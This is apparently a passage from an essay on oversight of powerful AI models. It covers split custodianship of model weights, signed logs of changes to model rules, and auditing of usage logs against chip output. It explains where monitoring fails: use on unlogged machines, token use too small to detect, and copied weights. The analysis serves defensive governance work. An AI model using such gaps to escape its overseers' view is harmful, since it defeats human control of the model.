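The custodian could also abuse its position by shutting down a developer's most valuable model, demanding concessions, or giving in to a government that wanted either. If the key is split among three custodians and any two can release it, no single custodian can block the developer or secretly help it. Splitting the key also makes outages rarer. If each custodian is available 99% of the time and they fail independently, at least two are available 99.97% of the time, so downtime is about 2.6 hours a year, compared with 88 for a single custodian.

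If the custodians may refuse only software that isn't on the approved list, they have little room for abuse, but someone still has to decide what goes on the list. Developers change their software constantly, and a custodian that doesn't understand the changes will approve whatever it receives. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes signing and logging every change to the rules by which a model runs, and having independent auditors compare those rules with what the provider has declared. Outsiders could then at least see afterwards what a careless custodian had approved.

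### A log that only honest people fill

The most serious objection is that the log might be complete only for people with nothing to hide. An auditor can detect a deleted entry from the gap in the numbering, but not a use that took place on another machine and never received a number. The auditor would see an unbroken record and might trust the developer more than before, although the one use that mattered was missing.

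Auditors could look for hidden use by comparing the log with the work that the chips did. Suppose a cluster can produce 240 million tokens a day and the log accounts for 96% of them. The remaining 9.6 million could be idle time, maintenance or hidden use. If Carla ran a large team of agents that produced 24 million tokens, they would not fit within that remainder. If she needed only 50,000 tokens to plan a break-in, that would be 0.02% of a day's capacity, and the comparison would not reveal it. The comparison also wouldn't help if she had copied unencrypted weights to a machine that the auditors didn't know about.
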